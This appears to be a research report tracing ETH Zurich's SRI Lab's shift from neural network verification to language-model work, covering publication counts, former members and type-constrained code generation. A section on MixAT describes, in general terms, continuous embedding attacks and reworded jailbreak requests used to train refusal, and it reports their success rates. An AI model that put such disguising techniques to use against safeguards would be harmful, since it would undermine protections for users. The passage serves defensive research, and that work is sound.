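The change is easy to see in *Martin T. Vechev*, the list of Vechev's papers on dblp, an online computer science bibliography. The table counts journal and conference papers up to 2025, but not preprints or software. Each paper goes in the leftmost column that fits its title. The first column includes randomised smoothing and certified fairness.

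| Year | Verification and certified training | Language-model security and privacy | Other language-model work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 2019 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2020 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2021 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2022 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2024 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2025 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Titles are only a rough guide to a paper's topic. *BaxBench*, for example, counts as security here, though it tests whether language models write code that is both correct and secure. The counts for 2025 are probably too low, because they include no papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

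The lab always worked on other subjects alongside verification. In 2018, when it published AI2, DiffAI and DeepZ, 19 of its 22 papers were on other subjects, such as smart contracts and computer networks. Verification and certified training made up about half of its papers in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 2 of 23 in 2024. Language models were the subject of 14 papers in 2024 and 12 of 17 in 2025.

Work on language models also displaced the lab's other subjects. The count in the last column fell from nine papers in 2022 to two in 2025, and the list has no papers on smart contracts or network configuration after 2022.

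The lab's move to language models began before ChatGPT made them famous. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev posted *Prompting Is Programming*, which introduced a query language for language models, in December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT's release. They must have started work on it before the release. Vechev had already co-written a paper on completing code with statistical language models in 2014, four years before AI2.

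### What remained of verification

The lab's verifiers stopped being a main subject of research around 2022. The newest paper listed in the documentation of SRI Lab's *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)* is PRIMA, from that year. The public version of MN-BaB for SABR-trained networks is adapted from the 2022 competition entry, according to SRI Lab's *MN-BaB*. Both programs may have changed later, and researchers at the lab kept using MN-BaB to measure certified accuracy, for instance in CTBENCH.

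CTBENCH and the work on Gaussian Loss Smoothing, both about certified training, appeared in 2025. A third paper from that year, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* by Sun, Mao and colleagues, criticises a common way of scoring smoothed classifiers, which is to average the certified radius over the test images, with a radius of 0 for misclassified ones.

A method can get a better score by improving on easy images and neglecting hard ones, because the radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), grows faster as p, the probability of the most common answer, approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 on an easy image adds 1.39σ to the radius. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 on a hard image makes a new proof possible but adds only 0.25σ. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods did make networks less robust on hard images. They also matched the best scores on CIFAR-10 with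 tricks such as discarding hard images during training.

In December 2025, Sun, Mao and Vechev posted another paper on randomised smoothing. None of the four newest publications on the lab's site in 2026 involves certification. Three test language models, one for a tendency to go along with false mathematical claims. The fourth, *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* by Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), comes from researchers who had worked on certified training and joint relaxations, but its goal is to save computation. The image classifiers it trains are built from true-or-false operations and need up to 37 times fewer of them than earlier designs.

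### Where the people went

SRI Lab's *Current Thesis Students and Interns* page lists former members, including many of the people who developed the methods in this report. The list is undated, so some of them may have moved again.

| Researcher | Work on verification or training | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Gagandeep Singh | DeepZ, DeepPoly, kPoly | Assistant professor, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
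| Dana Drachsler-Cohen | AI2 | Assistant professor, Technion |
| Timon Gehr | AI2, DeepZ, DeepPoly | Senior scientist, SRI Lab |
| Maximilian Baader | Approximation theorem for interval analysis | Postdoctoral researcher, SRI Lab |
| Petar Tsankov | AI2 | Co-founder and chief executive, LatticeFlow |
| Matthew Mirman | DiffAI | Founder and chief executive, anarchy.ai |
| Mislav Balunović | COLT, DeepG | Co-founder and chief technology officer, Invariant Labs |
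| Mark Niklas Müller | PRIMA, MN-BaB, SABR | Co-founder and chief technology officer, LogicStar |

Work on verification continues most visibly at the University of Illinois. The 2025 monograph by Singh and colleagues has eight authors, seven of whom work there. They include Singh and Sasa Misailovic, both former members of the ETH lab, and Huan Zhang, first author of the CROWN paper. Singh was the lead author of DeepPoly, and he and Zhang independently developed nearly the same method in 2018.

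The monograph also examines whether a robustness proof depends on anything meaningful in the image, a question the ETH verifiers left open. The ProFIt method divides a proof into pieces, one for each neuron's range of values. It ranks the pieces by importance, keeps only enough of them to preserve the proof, and identifies which parts of the image they respond to.

The proofs for ordinarily trained networks relied on image features that make no sense to a person. PGD training removed some of these features. Certified training removed all of them, but the proofs also missed some meaningful features, which fits the earlier evidence that certified training restricts networks too much. Methods that combine attacks with bounds kept the meaningful features and removed some of the meaningless ones.

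The companies have mostly moved further from proofs. LogicStar builds AI agents that write code, and Invariant Labs, which another company has since bought, worked on the security of AI agents. LatticeFlow, which specialises in robust machine learning, is closer to neural network verification. Tsankov and his co-founder Pavol Bielik also worked with Vechev and others on *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which turns the requirements of the EU's AI Act into tests for language models.

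Many researchers switched subjects while still at the lab, so departures can't explain the whole change. Nikola Jovanović, first author of the paper on the paradox of certified training, later led several papers on watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-generated text. Marc Fischer worked on the query language at about the same time as SABR and TAPS.

### Guaranteeing the output instead of the network

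Some of the lab's work on language models still offers formal guarantees, but these apply to what a model writes. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), Mündler, He and colleagues prevent a model from writing programs with type errors, such as returning text where a number is required.

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates. Constrained generation adds a checker that removes any candidate that cannot lead to a valid program.

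For types, this requires looking ahead. Suppose a TypeScript function has to return a number, s is a piece of text, and the model has written "return s". Ending the statement here would be a type error, so the checker blocks the semicolon. It has to accept s itself and allow a full stop, because s.length, the number of characters in s, is a number. After the full stop, it also allows toUpperCase, which produces text, because s.toUpperCase().length would be a number. It blocks "size" because text in TypeScript has no such property.

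Mündler and colleagues' checker starts from the type of the unfinished expression and searches for a series of operations that leads to the type the program needs. A checker that used only TypeScript's grammar would have accepted "return s;" because the statement is grammatical.

This resembles abstract interpretation. The type "number" stands for every number that an expression could produce, much as an interval stands for every value a neuron could take, and each operation has a rule for the type of its result. But the checker analyses the unfinished program rather than the model's weights, so the size of the network doesn't matter. The experiments included models with more than 30 billion parameters.

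On HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short programming tasks, the method cut compilation errors by more than half and increased the number of programs that did what the task asked. It can't guarantee that a program will compile or be correct, because the model may run out of space before finishing it, and a program without type errors can still return the wrong number. The guarantee covers only types, but programmers had already defined those precisely, while a chatbot's harmlessness has no such definition.

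Several of the lab's other papers use the same idea. A 2024 paper aimed to make constrained generation faster, and a 2025 paper extended it to diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. For these models, the checker has to determine whether the gaps in a text can still be filled correctly.

### Adversarial training for language models

In much of its work on language-model security and privacy, the lab looks for weaknesses in existing systems. *MixAT*, by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), is instead a defence that uses an idea from certified training. Stefan Balauca had earlier worked on Gaussian Loss Smoothing and CTBENCH.

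The aim is to train a model to refuse harmful requests even when someone has disguised them. Developers can produce the training examples in two ways:

- Continuous attacks change the embeddings of a request, using gradients as PGD does for images. They are fast, but the resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any text. Models trained on them often remain vulnerable to reworded requests.
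- Discrete attacks change the words themselves. They produce requests that a user could really type, but generating them takes much more computation.

MixAT starts from a reworded request and makes a continuous attack around it, much as SABR places a small box around an attacked image. Both methods train on a small region near a point already known to be difficult. SABR computes bounds for its region, and a separate verifier can later prove the network robust, whereas MixAT only searches its region, and no verifier can yet prove robustness for models as large as the ones it trains.

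Dékány and colleagues therefore had to rely on attacks for the evaluation too. They counted a request as a failure if at least one of several attacks succeeded on it. This is stricter than reporting each attack separately. If three attacks each succeed on 20 percent of requests, the combined failure rate can be from 20 to 60 percent, depending on how much they overlap. By this measure, MixAT's failure rate was below 20 percent, compared with more than 50 percent for earlier defences. A stronger attack could raise that rate, just as it could lower an image classifier's empirical accuracy.

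### Why did the lab change subject?

The lab's website states its new emphasis without giving a reason, so any explanation has to start from the record.

The difficulty of scaling verifiers to larger networks probably contributed to the lab's move to other work. DeepT (2021) is the only paper in Vechev's list up to 2025 whose title is about certifying transformers. After MN-BaB, most of the lab's certification papers were about training, theory or special kinds of network. One would expect this if the researchers saw little chance of extending their verifiers to language models. Progress on images had also slowed, at least at the larger radius of 8/255.

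But scale doesn't explain why work on smart contracts and computer networks disappeared from the list at the same time, since neither subject depended on bounding a huge neural network. Something about language models must also have attracted the researchers.

One attraction of studying language models is that their failures affect people now. A model that leaks personal information or writes insecure code can harm its users, while few attackers have a reason to change every pixel of a small photograph by two brightness steps. This may help explain the large number of papers on security and privacy, but it explains less well the papers on mathematics or on choosing the cheapest model for a question.

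Students' interests may explain more of the range of subjects. Several researchers changed subject partway through their time at the lab, and some then founded companies in the new area. A publication list can't show whether they led the change or followed Vechev, or what role funding played. Lack of industrial interest in verification seems unlikely to be the main reason for the changes, since LogicStar's biography of Mark Müller mentions collaborations with Porsche, Mercedes, Airbus and the Swiss railways.

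The lab therefore seems more likely to have moved on because language models attracted it than because it lost faith in verification. Researchers elsewhere still found the subject worthwhile, and eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, four years after the lab's last entry.
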